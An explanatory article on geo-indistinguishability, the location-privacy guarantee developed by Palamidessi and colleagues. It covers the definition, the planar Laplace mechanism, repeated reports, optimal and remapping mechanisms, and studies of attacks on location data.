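# Geo-indistinguishability: Catuscia Palamidessi's work on location privacy

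## What the guarantee promises

Geo-indistinguishability is a mathematical guarantee of privacy for people who send an approximate location to a service they do not trust. It applies to services that need the user's rough location, such as a restaurant search or a weather forecast. Catuscia Palamidessi, a computer scientist at Inria (the French national institute for computer science) and the École Polytechnique near Paris, developed it with her École Polytechnique colleagues Miguel Andrés, Nicolás Bordenabe and Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis. Their paper circulated from 2012, and they presented it in November 2013 at CCS, a computer security conference.

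*Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) uses the running example of a user in Paris who wants to find nearby restaurants with good reviews. The phone could send its exact coordinates, but a provider that collects these over time can work out where the user lives and works, and often the user's religion or politics too. The phone therefore sends a different point, close enough for the search to be useful. The user accepts that the provider will learn the rough area but wants to keep the address private. Chatzikokolakis (2014), in lecture slides also titled *Geo-indistinguishability*, aims to hide the user's location rather than identity, with a formal definition that does not depend on what the adversary already knows, a method that is easy to compute, and no trusted third party. The adversary is anyone who sees the reported point, including the provider.

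### Why earlier notions did not fit

For years the most popular approach was k-anonymity, which researchers borrowed from database privacy. In the usual version, a trusted server collects queries from many users, removes their names, and replaces each exact position with a "cloaking region" that contains at least k users. The provider then cannot tell which of the k people sent the query, but it may still know exactly where they all are. *Unraveling an Old Cloak* (Shokri, Troncoso and colleagues, 2010) describes a case where k users are all in one bar. The cloaking region is then the bar, and increasing k does not improve anyone's location privacy.

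Cloaking can even make matters worse. In an example from Shokri and colleagues, the adversary knows that people on a certain street are usually at home late in the evening, and the server always picks the smallest region with four active users. If the region extends past two nearer houses to include two more distant ones, the adversary learns that the people in the nearer houses are out or not using the service, and that the four users in the region are at home. The query is still anonymous among those four users, but they have no location privacy left.

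One variant of k-anonymity tries to hide the user's location. The phone sends the real location along with k − 1 dummy locations, and the provider answers all k queries. This works only if every dummy looks as likely as the real location, which a point in the middle of the Seine would not. Generating more realistic dummies requires detailed data about the phone's surroundings, and the adversary may still know something the designers did not consider.

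Another line of work measured privacy by how wrong the adversary is likely to be. *Quantifying Location Privacy* (Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues, 2011) multiplies the probability that the adversary assigns to each possible location after an attack by that location's distance from the true one, then adds up the results. An adversary who puts 80% on the right building and 20% on one 200 m away has an expected error of 40 m. Users can understand this number, and it tracks something they care about. But it depends on the adversary's prior, the probabilities that the adversary assigns to the user's possible locations before seeing any report. If the provider already knows that the user works in that building, the error for the same report may be close to zero.

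Mechanisms built on this measure, expected error, also depend on the adversary's prior. In *Protecting Location Privacy*, Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012) computed the best obfuscation for a given user profile and limit on the loss of service quality. Someone who does not know the adversary's prior, or who faces several adversaries with different priors, has no single profile to use in the calculation. In *Dynamic Differential Location Privacy with Personalized Error Bounds*, Yu, Liu and Pu (2017) describe the field as having moved from k-anonymity to two statistical notions, expected error and geo-indistinguishability.

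Differential privacy already offered a guarantee independent of the prior. Changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. This suits statistics about many people, such as commuting patterns, but the restaurant search involves one person, whose location is the entire database. Differential privacy would require the report to look almost the same whether that person is in Paris or in London, so no provider could use it to suggest a restaurant. Rinku Dewri had tried to adapt the idea by requiring similar outputs only within a chosen set of k locations. Andrés and colleagues object that this gives no protection outside the set, and that a phone could satisfy the rule without any randomness by always reporting the set's central point.

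### The definition

A mechanism, written K, is a random rule that turns the true location into the location that the phone reports. If the user is at x, then K(x)(Z) is the probability that the reported point falls in the area Z. The prior π gives the adversary's initial probability π(x) for each location. After seeing a report in Z, the adversary updates to a posterior σ by Bayes' rule:

σ(x) = K(x)(Z) π(x) / Σ K(x′)(Z) π(x′)

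The sum runs over all locations x′ where the user might be. Only K is under the user's control, so the definition restricts K alone. A mechanism satisfies ε-geo-indistinguishability if, for every two locations x and x′ and every area Z,

K(x)(Z) ≤ e^(εd(x,x′)) K(x′)(Z)

Here d(x,x′) is the straight-line distance between the two places. Since the inequality also holds with x and x′ swapped, it bounds the ratio of the two probabilities from both sides. Any given report must be nearly as likely from one place as from another close by, but its probability may differ greatly between places far apart.

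Simple rounding therefore fails to meet the guarantee. If a phone reports the centre of the user's grid square, two neighbours a few metres apart on either side of a grid line always send different reports. Each neighbour's report has zero probability from the other's location, so the ratio between the probabilities is infinite. To meet the guarantee, a report that is possible from one place must be possible from every other place, however unlikely. Random noise whose probability falls off exponentially with distance meets this requirement.

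The parameter ε sets the level of privacy per unit of distance, and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. Few people would know what value to enter, so Andrés and colleagues suggest that the user choose a radius r and a privacy level ℓ within that radius, and then set ε = ℓ/r. Suppose the user in Paris wants a factor of at most 4 between any two places within 200 m of each other. Then ℓ = ln 4, about 1.386, and ε = 1.386/0.2 km, or about 6.93 per km.

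A value of ε indicates how strong the protection is only if its unit is given. A setting of 6.93 per km is the same as 0.00693 per metre. If software that measures in metres received the value 6.93, it would allow a factor of about 1,000 between points one metre apart, which is effectively no privacy.

With the correct unit, the factor grows quickly with the distance between the places. The last column below is for an adversary who considers only two places possible and thinks they are equally likely before seeing the report.

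| Distance between the two places | Largest factor | Highest probability for either place after one report |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.41 | 59% |
| 100 m | 2 | 67% |
| 200 m | 4 | 80% |
| 400 m | 16 | 94% |
| 1 km | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing the posterior for x by the posterior for x′ cancels the sum and leaves

σ(x)/σ(x′) = [K(x)(Z)/K(x′)(Z)] × [π(x)/π(x′)]

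The adversary's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio that the definition bounds. For two places 200 m apart, one report can shift the odds by at most a factor of 4 in either direction. Even odds can become at most 4 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 can become at most 36 to 1, or about 97%. The guarantee limits how much the report adds to what the adversary already knew, so an adversary who was nearly certain beforehand stays nearly certain.

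The table also shows that this user's protection is strong only over short distances. In their introduction, Andrés and colleagues give an example with strong privacy within a radius of about 1 km. The provider can tell Paris from London but cannot place the user within the 7th arrondissement. At ε = 6.93 per km, the provider may well learn the arrondissement. A user who wants the factor of 4 to hold across a full kilometre needs ε = 1.39 per km, which makes the reported locations on average five times as far from the true location.

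### Two equivalent ways to read it

The inequality compares probabilities of reports, but a user is more likely to ask what the provider can conclude. Two theorems restate the inequality in those terms. Andrés and colleagues took them from a more general result that the same four people presented in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics* at the privacy conference PETS in 2013. Each theorem gives a condition that a mechanism meets for all priors if and only if it is geo-indistinguishable.

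One theorem compares what an adversary concludes with and without an extra step that hides the true location. Suppose the phone first moves the user's position to a nearby street corner, never more than 100 m away, and only then applies the mechanism. Whatever the prior, the probability that the adversary assigns to any location after seeing the output differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2εd), where d is the largest distance the hiding step can move anyone. For the user in Paris and a shift of 100 m, the bound is 4. The exponent contains a 2 because the shift affects Bayes' rule twice, in the term for the location itself and in the sum in the denominator. The provider therefore concludes much the same as it would if the phone had never held the exact position.

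Both sets of conclusions may be far from what the adversary believed at the start. The other theorem limits how much a report can change the beliefs of an adversary who already knows the neighbourhood. Within an area of diameter d, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(εd). Suppose the provider knows that the user is somewhere in a block 100 m across, where the factor is 2, and gives one building a probability of 10%. After the report, that probability lies between 5% and 20%. In a courtyard 20 m across, the factor is 1.15, so a report is less help in narrowing down the location when the adversary already knows it more precisely.

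### What an adversary can still learn

Neither theorem guarantees that a provider cannot find the user's exact location. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that the user is at an airport but not which one. Any report accurate enough for a restaurant search reveals the city, and if that city has only one airport, the attacker learns the user's exact location even though the mechanism satisfies the definition.

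This can also happen over distances much shorter than those between cities. If the provider knows that the user in Paris is at one of two clinics 1 km apart, the bounds in the table allow a single report to take it from even odds to near certainty. The provider's remaining uncertainty depends on how many plausible places lie close to the true one, which the mechanism does not control. "A factor of 4 within 200 m" therefore does not guarantee that the provider will always be unsure of the user's location by 200 m.

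Palamidessi and her coauthors reply that no definition could do better. Any report that helps a restaurant search must separate some places from others, and for some prior that separation is all the information the adversary lacked. A guarantee of small leakage under every prior would therefore rule out every useful mechanism. They add that differential privacy has the same limit, citing an example by Cynthia Dwork, one of its inventors. An adversary who knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns her height from the published average, even if the publisher added noise to satisfy differential privacy.

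The impossibility argument is sound, but the comparison is less reassuring for the phone user than it seems. Gross's height can be learned whether or not her own record is in the database, so she loses nothing by taking part. The traveller at the airport, however, reveals the city by sending the report, and could have kept it secret by not sending one. Geo-indistinguishability limits how much a report helps distinguish between nearby places, but the user has already chosen to reveal the wider area by asking for restaurants.

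### Where the definition comes from

The inequality predates 2013. Standard differential privacy also uses a distance, though few people write it that way. The distance between two databases is the number of individuals whose data differ, and the permitted factor is e raised to ε times that number. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues studied the effect of replacing this distance with any other measure of distance. Their example for locations is a person who does not mind revealing that he is in Paris rather than New York, but would rather not reveal that he is at the Moulin Rouge instead of his office in Place d'Italie.

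The same change helps with ordinary databases. Suppose a social network wants to publish the earliest date on which any member of some group registered, with dates spread over about 5,000 days. Standard differential privacy has to hide a change in one member's date across the whole range, which takes so much noise that the answer is almost useless. If blurring each date by about five days is enough, the network can add far less noise. However, this gives weaker protection against someone who only wants to know whether a member joined early or late.

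Reed and Pierce had written down the general inequality in 2010, in *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*. They were designing a programming language that automatically checks whether a program is differentially private, which required a notion of distance for every type of data. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues reached it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) while working on discrimination. They wanted a bank or an advertiser to treat similar people similarly, so they required that two people who are close on a scale of relevant similarity receive each possible outcome with nearly the same probability. One version of their condition is the same inequality, with people in place of locations. They considered the choice of scale one of the hardest parts of their proposal, since somebody has to decide who counts as similar to whom.

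Straight-line distance is a natural scale for locations. Andrés and colleagues believed they were the first to study privacy under this distance. They also supplied an efficient way to generate the noise on a phone, which the general theory had lacked.

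## Adding the noise, for one report and for many

A phone can meet the definition by adding random noise of the right shape. Andrés and colleagues started from the Laplace distribution, the standard noise for single numbers in differential privacy, and used a version of it for two dimensions. If the user is at x, the phone reports a point z with probability density

D(x)(z) = (ε²/2π) e^(−εd(x,z))

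The planar Laplace mechanism draws the reported location from a probability density that is highest at the true location and falls off equally in every direction. For the user in Paris, with ε = 6.93 per km, the density halves with every 100 m of distance. The constant ε²/2π makes the total probability equal to 1.

To check that this meets the definition, compare the densities of the same report z from two places x and x′. The constant cancels, which leaves

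D(x)(z) / D(x′)(z) = e^(ε[d(x′,z) − d(x,z)])

By the triangle inequality, d(x′,z) is at most d(x′,x) + d(x,z). The difference in the square brackets is therefore at most d(x,x′), so the ratio is at most e^(εd(x,x′)). This bound holds at every point z, so it also holds for the total probability over any area Z, as the definition requires.

Adding one-dimensional Laplace noise to each coordinate separately, with the same ε, does not meet the definition. The exponent then contains the sum of the north–south and east–west distances, which on a diagonal is 41% longer than the straight-line distance.

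### Drawing a point

The density depends only on the distance from the user, so the phone can draw a direction and a distance independently. Every direction is equally likely. For the distance, the phone has to allow for the fact that a ring around the user has more room the larger it is. The probability that the reported point lies within distance r is

C(r) = 1 − (1 + εr) e^(−εr)

The phone draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and looks for the r at which C(r) = p. Multiplying (1 + εr) e^(−εr) = 1 − p by −1/e gives an equation of the form we^w = (p − 1)/e, with w = −(1 + εr). The Lambert W function solves equations of this form, and many numerical libraries include it. The result is

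r = −(1/ε) [W₋₁((p − 1)/e) + 1]

The subscript selects the solution below −1. The e in the fraction is Euler's number, about 2.718, as in the formula in *Efficient Utility Improvement for Location Privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi, 2017). It is easy to misread as ε. With ε = 6.93 in its place, the phone would never report a point within 296 m of the user, and the guarantee would fail.

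Suppose the Paris user's phone draws p = 0.5. Then (p − 1)/e is −0.184, W₋₁ of that is −2.678, and r is 1.678/6.93 km, or about 242 m. If the phone draws an angle of 60° from due east, it reports a point 121 m east and 210 m north of the user.

Half of all reports fall within 242 m of the true location. The mean distance, which is the quality loss, is 2/ε, or about 289 m, whatever the prior. According to Andrés and colleagues, 95% of reports at this setting fall within 690 m and 99.2% within 1 km.

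### Rounding and truncation

Phones store coordinates with a limited number of digits, so the reported location is always a point on some grid. In exact arithmetic, rounding to this grid after adding the noise does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the rounding does not use the true location again. Rounding the true location without adding noise does not provide this guarantee.

Finite precision changes this slightly. The points a phone can generate lie on circles around the user, and the gaps between them widen with distance. The probability of reporting a grid point is the total probability of the generated points nearest to it, and the number of those points depends slightly on where the user is. The probability of the same report can therefore differ between two neighbouring places by slightly more than ε allows. Mironov had shown in 2012 that rounding effects of this kind break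 differential privacy in standard implementations of one-dimensional Laplace noise.

Andrés and colleagues compensate by drawing the noise with a slightly smaller parameter ε′, chosen so that

ε′ + (1/u) ln[(q + 2e^(ε′u)) / (q − 2e^(ε′u))] ≤ ε, where q = u/(r_max δ)

Here u is the grid spacing, δ is the precision of the angle, and r_max is the largest distance that the guarantee must cover. For a 10 m grid and a range of 100 km, the correction is negligible with 16 significant digits, the usual double precision. With seven digits, ε′ must fall from 6.93 to about 6.50 per km, which adds nearly 7% to the noise. On a 1 m grid with seven digits, no value of ε′ satisfies the condition.

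The limit r_max is necessary because the gaps between generated points eventually become wider than the grid squares. Some distant grid points then have zero probability from one place and positive probability from the place next to it. To avoid this, the full mechanism reports only points inside a fixed region. If the noise moves a point outside the region, the phone reports the nearest grid point inside. The region does not depend on where the user is, so this step, like rounding, reveals nothing more about the user's location. Redrawing until a point lands inside would be less safe, because the chance of landing inside depends on that location.

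### The restaurant search

A weather forecast hardly changes over a few hundred metres, so a weather app can simply send the noisy point. A restaurant search has to cover a wider area to allow for the noise. Suppose the user in Paris wants every restaurant within 300 m. The reported point is within 690 m of the user with 95% probability, and in that case a circle of radius 990 m around it contains the whole 300 m circle around the user. The app therefore requests all restaurants within 990 m of the reported point, then uses the true location, which stays on the phone, to discard those more than 300 m from the user. In the other 5% of cases the list may miss some restaurants, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

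The cost is extra data, since the larger circle has nearly 11 times the area. Using Google's interface for place data, Andrés and colleagues found an average of 137 restaurants per square kilometre in Paris and 22 in Buenos Aires, at 0.84 KB each. They estimated the extra data per search as follows, for a search radius of 300 m around the user:

| Largest factor within 200 m | Paris, 90% confidence | Paris, 95% | Paris, 99% | Buenos Aires, 95% |
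|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 KB | 216 KB | 359 KB | 34 KB |
| 4 | 235 KB | 318 KB | 539 KB | 51 KB |
| 2 | 698 KB | 974 KB | 1.7 MB | 156 KB |

Even the largest figure was comparable to 35 seconds of YouTube streaming at the time.

The app must fix the radius in advance, from ε and the desired confidence, independently of the noise it draws. Requesting a circle just large enough each time would save data, but it would reveal the user's distance from the reported point. In the draw above, the noise was 242 m, so a radius of 542 m would have been enough. A provider that knew the app always covers 300 m could subtract that from the radius and conclude that the user was exactly 242 m from the reported point.

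### Comparison with other mechanisms

Andrés and colleagues also compared their mechanism with two others on a square map of 81 cells, each 100 m wide. One, a simple form of cloaking, reports the centre of a block of nine cells. The other, by Shokri and colleagues, computes the best obfuscation for a given prior. They set all three mechanisms to the same quality loss, about 107 m, and measured the adversary's expected error.

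The test used three priors, each spread evenly over part of the map. The planar Laplace mechanism left the adversary with a larger error than either cloaking or Shokri's mechanism did when the latter was computed as if every cell were equally likely. Only Shokri's mechanism computed for the adversary's actual prior did better. This supports choosing the planar Laplace mechanism when the prior is unknown, but the test was small. It also used ε = 16.2 per km, which allows a factor of about 26 within 200 m, far more than the factor of 4 that the user in Paris wants.

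### Repeated reports

People usually search more than once. If the phone draws fresh noise for each search, the factors multiply, and Andrés and colleagues show that n reports together satisfy only nε-geo-indistinguishability. For the user in Paris, the factor of 4 within 200 m becomes 16 after two reports, 1,024 after five and more than a million after ten.

These are upper limits, but an adversary can exploit repeated reports simply by averaging them. The root-mean-square distance between the true location and one report is √6/ε, or about 353 m. The noise has no preferred direction, so if the user stays in one place, averaging n reports divides this error by √n. After 100 reports the error is about 35 m, which may be enough to identify a building. Choosing the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, instead of their average, reduces the error to about 29 m. An app that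 updates the location every minute collects 100 reports in under two hours.

The phone could make up for this by adding more noise to each report. But to keep the factor of 4 within 200 m over 30 searches, it would have to divide ε by 30. The mean distance between the true and reported locations would then rise from 289 m to 8.7 km, which is too far for a restaurant search.

If the phone resends the old point only while the user stays put, an observer can't average out the noise, but the repetition reveals that the user has not moved. A user who had moved a few metres would have sent a different point, so the scheme does not satisfy geo-indistinguishability.

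In *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces* (2013, presented at PETS in 2014), Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati also randomize the decision to repeat a point. The phone first predicts a suitable report from what it has already sent. In their experiments, the prediction was the last point the phone had drawn with fresh noise. The phone then tests whether the prediction is within a threshold distance of the true location, adding Laplace noise to the threshold so that nearby locations pass with similar probabilities. If the prediction passes, the phone sends it; otherwise it draws a new point.

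The test and the new noise each use up part of a total ε. With the settings in the experiments, a test uses about 46% as much ε as a new point. A search therefore uses 0.46 times the ε of a new point when the prediction passes and 1.46 times when it does not, so the method saves ε only if more than 46% of predictions pass. A separate rule stops the phone from using more than the total, so the guarantee holds even when the predictions are poor.

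The experiments used GPS records from 182 people and about 9,000 taxi trajectories, all from Beijing. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues simulated searches about a minute or an hour apart and allowed a factor of 10 within 100 m for a day of about 30 searches. With independent noise, 90% of reports fell within about 5 km of the user. Prediction reduced this distance by 1.3 to 1.9 km, and the average error by 500 to 700 m. When they instead fixed the 90% distance at 3 km, prediction raised the number of searches the budget could cover from about 17 to 24. This number reached 50 for the most frequent users when the phone skipped the test after short intervals, on the assumption that the user could not have gone far. Taxis with long gaps between searches were too hard to predict, and independent noise worked better for them.

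These savings are not enough to make the restaurant search practical. An error of up to 3 km is too large for someone on foot, and a factor of 10 within 100 m means a factor of 100 within 200 m. Once the budget runs out, the user should in principle stop using the service, which Chatzikokolakis and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest resetting the budget each day, but leave open when this is justified. Most people return to the same home every night, so a provider that keeps its records can still combine reports from different days.

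### Changing the definition

*Concentrated Geo-Privacy* (Liang and Yi, 2023) handles repeated reports differently. Its definition, which follows an earlier variant of differential privacy, limits a kind of average of the ratio between probabilities instead of strictly limiting the ratio itself. This allows the phone to use Gaussian noise (the bell curve), under which very large ratios are possible but rare.

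The advantage comes when a user sends many reports from one place. For an adversary, n Gaussian reports are as informative as a single report with √n times less noise. The phone can therefore protect n reports by increasing the noise by a factor of √n, where the strict definition requires a factor of n. For 30 searches, that is about 5.5 instead of 30. Liang and Yi also show that the original definition does not allow this smaller increase. The user gives up the strict limit for each report, and over 30 searches an average error of 289 m would still grow to about 1.6 km. *Differential privacy for geometric data* (2025), a thesis from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, extends the idea with rules for dividing the privacy budget while the reports are being sent.

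### How often is too often?

The research had long distinguished "sporadic" from "continuous" use without defining the boundary between them. Mendes, Cunha and Vilela (2020), in *Impact of Frequency of Location Reports on the Privacy Level of Geo-indistinguishability*, studied the effect of report frequency by applying the planar Laplace mechanism to real movement data and varying the minimum time between reports. They used localization attacks, which estimate where the user is at each moment from a profile of the user's habits, and a tracking attack, which fits the whole sequence of reports to a road map.

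Tracking became less effective as reports became rarer, while the results of the localization attacks stayed roughly constant. Mendes and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to treat reports as independent when use is sporadic. That conclusion fits an adversary who wants to follow someone along a route, but it is less reassuring for places the user visits repeatedly. Someone who sends one report a day from home is a sporadic user, but after 100 days the provider has 100 reports to average.

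The study also found that the adversary's error began to rise in proportion to the quality loss only once there was enough noise. In its setting, useful protection required ε of at most 4 per km. The user in Paris, at 6.93 per km, would exceed this limit even for a single report. Lowering ε to 4 per km would raise the mean distance from 289 m to 500 m.

### A test on 100,000 trajectories

Repetition is an even larger problem when an organisation publishes whole trajectories. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2026) studies YJMob100K, a public dataset that records the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers had replaced coordinates with positions on an unnamed grid and dates with numbered days, but had not used geo-indistinguishability.

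Mishra and colleagues first identified the city by rotating and flipping the grid in eight ways and comparing its density of people with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya was the clear match. To find the dates, they looked for days without the usual commuting peaks. Five of these were weekdays, one of them a Tuesday, and only one sequence of Japanese public holidays between 2015 and 2024 fitted, which meant the data began on 15 September 2019. A sharp drop in activity on day 27 matched the arrival of Typhoon Hagibis.

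They then measured how easily someone with a little outside knowledge could single out a person's record. Knowing one place and time was enough to single out about 13% of users, and knowing two was enough for about 97%. Home and workplace together were unique for about 68% of users, and adding a third frequently visited place raised this to about 91%. For ethical reasons, they did not identify anyone by name.

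These figures describe the dataset as published. As a possible remedy, Mishra and colleagues added planar Laplace noise with a privacy radius of 1 km to every point, but Nagoya was still the best match. This does not contradict the guarantee, which protects short distances, and noise on that scale leaves the outline of a large city recognisable. The more damaging result is that the noise made estimates of where people lived only somewhat less accurate, because each person's record contained many reports from the same address.

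Two other remedies worked no better. Replacing some grid cells with random ones either left homes and workplaces easy to find or badly distorted the population figures that make such data useful. Shuffling the grid cells separately for each user made the data almost useless for most analyses, yet Nagoya still came out as the most likely city.

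## Reducing the loss of accuracy, and how much remains

The planar Laplace mechanism spreads its noise equally in all directions, so it is as likely to report a point in the Seine as one on a busy street the same distance away. For the user in Paris, the reported location is on average 289 m from the true one. Palamidessi and her colleagues found two ways to reduce that distance without weakening the guarantee, both using information about where people usually are. One computes the best possible mechanism for a small set of places. The other corrects each noisy point after the phone has generated it.

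### The optimal mechanism

Bordenabe, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2014), in *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy*, divide the map into a limited number of places and treat the probability of each report as an unknown. Write k(x,z) for the probability that the phone reports z when the user is at x, and π(x) for the probability that the user is at x. The best mechanism is the solution of this problem:

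minimise Σ π(x) k(x,z) d(x,z), summing over x and z

subject to

k(x,z) ≤ e^(εd(x,x′)) k(x′,z) for all places x, x′ and z

Σ k(x,z) = 1 for every x, summing over z

k(x,z) ≥ 0 for all x and z

The objective is to minimise the quality loss. The first condition is the guarantee, and the other two make the numbers for each true location a valid set of probabilities. The quality loss and the conditions are all linear in the unknowns, so standard linear programming software can find the minimum. The prior π appears only in the quality loss, so a wrong prior makes the reports less accurate but does not affect the guarantee.

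Suppose the user in Paris can only be at A or B, 200 m apart, and the phone can only report A or B. If both are equally likely, the best mechanism reports the true place 80% of the time. It cannot do so more often, because the ratio of 80% to 20% is already 4, the most allowed at this distance. The report is 200 m off the other 20% of the time, so the quality loss is 40 m. Planar Laplace noise, rounded to the nearer of the two places, would report the wrong place about 30% of the time, for a quality loss of 61 m.

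If the user is at A 90% of the time, the same 80–20 rule still loses 40 m on average, but a phone that always reports A is wrong only 10% of the time and loses 20 m. Always reporting A meets the guarantee trivially, since the report is the same from both places, and it is the best solution whenever the prior probability of A is above 80%. The average loss is lower, but every search the user makes from B now starts from the wrong place.

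Under an optimal mechanism, the adversary's error equals the quality loss. To improve on the report, the adversary would have to replace some reported location z with a better guess z′. But the phone could make the same replacement before reporting, which would reduce the quality loss. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because the replacement doesn't depend on the true location. An optimal mechanism already has the smallest possible loss, so no such replacement exists, and the adversary's best guess is the reported location. In the example, the adversary's error is 40 m with equal priors and 20 m with unequal ones.

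This argument works only if the phone and the adversary use the same distance to measure mistakes. An adversary who counts only exact hits may do better by guessing somewhere other than the reported location, because the report with the smallest average distance can lie between several likelier places.

The equality also holds only for the prior used in the calculation. Bordenabe and colleagues tested what happens when the adversary knows more, using GPS records of 86 people in Beijing. They computed mechanisms from each person's whole day, then gave the adversary a separate prior for the morning, afternoon or night. Their mechanism and Shokri's left the adversary with the same error under the whole-day prior, but theirs generally left a larger error under the other three priors.

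### Fewer conditions

The guarantee requires one condition for every ordered pair of places and every possible report, which makes 122,500 conditions for 50 places. Many of these are redundant. For example, if k(x,z) is at most twice k(m,z), and k(m,z) is at most twice k(x′,z), then k(x,z) is at most four times k(x′,z), with no need for a separate condition. When m lies on the straight line between x and x′, the conditions for x and m and for m and x′ combine to give exactly the factor that the guarantee requires for x and x′.

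Bordenabe and colleagues extend this to routes that are not quite straight. They link some of the places into a network, called a spanning graph or spanner, in which the route between any two places is at most δ times the straight-line distance, where δ is called the stretch. They impose the guarantee only along the links, using ε/δ instead of ε. The route between two places a distance d apart is at most δd long, so it gives a factor of at most e^(εd), and the original guarantee holds for every pair. To build the network, they go through the pairs from the closest to the farthest and add a direct link only where the existing route is too long.

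The stricter ε along the links adds some noise. At a stretch of 1.05, the Paris user's ε of 6.93 per km would become 6.60. On the 50 most popular places in the Beijing data, this stretch reduced the number of conditions by 71%, from 87,250 to 25,551. With a factor of 2 between neighbouring cells about 700 m apart, the median quality loss was 946 m at a stretch of 1.05 and 1,018 m at 1.2.

The time saved is much larger. Bordenabe and colleagues measured these times for 75 places on a laptop, with two standard methods of solving linear programs:

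| Stretch | Dual simplex | Interior point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (exact) | 29 min 26 s | over 1 hour |
| 1.1 | 1 min 12 s | 55 s |
| 1.2 | 42 s | 12 s |
| 1.5 | 19 s | 2 s |

Shokri's program took about 11 minutes for the same number of places, though with different software.

But 75 places do not cover much of a city. In *Trading Optimality for Performance in Location Privacy*, Chatzikokolakis, Haddad and colleagues (2017) estimate that the Latin Quarter of Paris alone needs 225 cells of 100 m. They keep only the conditions between places within a fixed distance of each other and tighten ε to compensate. Their method took 226 minutes for 225 places, while the exact program needed more than two days for 169. On the 169 places, their method raised the quality loss by 8%.

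The survey *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (2025) dates this kind of optimisation to the 2014 paper, although Shokri independently proposed a very similar program that year. Researchers are still trying to make the program handle more places. Most early methods stopped at 100 and later ones at about 1,000, but Liu and Qiu (2025) reach 5,000 in *PANDA*. Each user sends the server a random selection of places, chosen with probabilities that depend on the true one, and the server solves the program only for those places. The quality loss averaged 1.36 times the optimum. In exchange, the guarantee may fail with a small probability, though violations in their tests were rarer than one in ten million.

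Sharing the calculation among users creates a privacy risk. In some versions, each phone uploads a table of distances around its true location. Oluwole, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTA-LP*, found that these tables can reveal more than the privacy budget allows. In their test, 80% to 97% of samples exceeded the budget, depending on the table. In their system, phones upload a compressed, noisy version instead, and its leakage counts against the budget. On road maps of Rome, New York and London, this gave a lower average loss than the planar Laplace mechanism. Both systems depend on a server that coordinates many users, and even 5,000 cells of 100 m would cover less than half of Paris.

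### Remapping

In *Efficient Utility Improvement for Location Privacy*, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues avoid the large calculation. The phone draws a planar Laplace point as before and then moves it to a more plausible position. If the noisy point falls in the Seine, for example, the phone can move it to the bank. It needs a list of places with weights for their popularity, which might come from past use of the service or from a map of shops and restaurants. The steps are:

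1. Draw a noisy point z.
2. Find all listed places within the distance that covers 99% of the noise, which is 958 m for the user in Paris.
3. If there are too few, report z unchanged. The threshold in the experiments was 20.
4. Multiply each place's weight by e^(−εd), where d is its distance from z, and scale the results to add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, these are the probabilities that an average user who produced z was at each place.
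5. Report the point with the smallest average distance to these places, weighted by their probabilities.

The last step minimises the expected distance from the true location, whereas the weighted average of the coordinates minimises the expected squared distance. Suppose the true location is A with 80% probability and B, 200 m away, with 20%. The weighted average is 40 m from A and has an expected distance of 64 m from the true location, compared with 40 m for A. The Weiszfeld algorithm, a short iterative calculation, finds the point that minimises the expected distance. Each remapping took a few milliseconds in the experiments.

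Like rounding, remapping does not use the true location again, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, which already covers the total probability of all the noisy points that lead to a given report. Remapping also cannot reduce the adversary's error, because an adversary who had the noisy point could do the same remapping without the phone's help.

In the two-place example, remapping matches the optimal mechanism when the user is at A 90% of the time. No report can shift the 9-to-1 odds by more than a factor of 4, so A remains more likely and the phone always reports A. When the two places are equally likely beforehand, remapping selects the nearer one, and the loss is 61 m, compared with 40 m for the optimal mechanism.

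The list must describe people in general. If the phone used its owner's history, it would tend to move reports to the owner's home or workplace, and the provider could learn the history from the reports. A general list can harm people with unusual habits, such as someone who is on a boat in the Seine. Published popularity figures can also expose the people whose data they are based on, so Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy noise to the list. In their test with about 5,000 contributors, the noise reduced the list's benefit only slightly.

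They evaluated remapping on check-ins from two social networks, Gowalla and Brightkite. They built the list from 80% of the users and tested remapping on the other 20%, so the phone had no information about the people in the test. The privacy level was a factor of 1.4 within 100 m.

| | Gowalla | Brightkite |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss without remapping | 594 m | 594 m |
| Mean loss with remapping | 499 m | 503 m |
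| Users with any increase in loss | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| Users with an increase of 10% or more | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The improvement of about 16% is modest, but most users benefit. On a grid of 100 cells in San Francisco, small enough for a linear program to compute the optimum, remapped planar Laplace noise came close to that optimum at this strict setting. The gap was wider when the permitted factor was larger.

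Enlarging the cells so that the linear program covers a whole city does not solve the problem. With 2 km cells over San Francisco, the optimal mechanism reported the user's own cell more than 99% of the time wherever the prior was above zero, so two neighbours on opposite sides of a cell border were almost as easy to tell apart as under simple rounding.

### Is the remaining noise worth it?

Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, argue that researchers had adopted the guarantee without asking what its numbers mean. Published settings ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 10 within the chosen radius, with no agreement on what counted as strong. They restate the definition for an adversary who has to choose between two equally likely places. After any report, the probability of a wrong choice is at least

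1/(1 + e^(εd))

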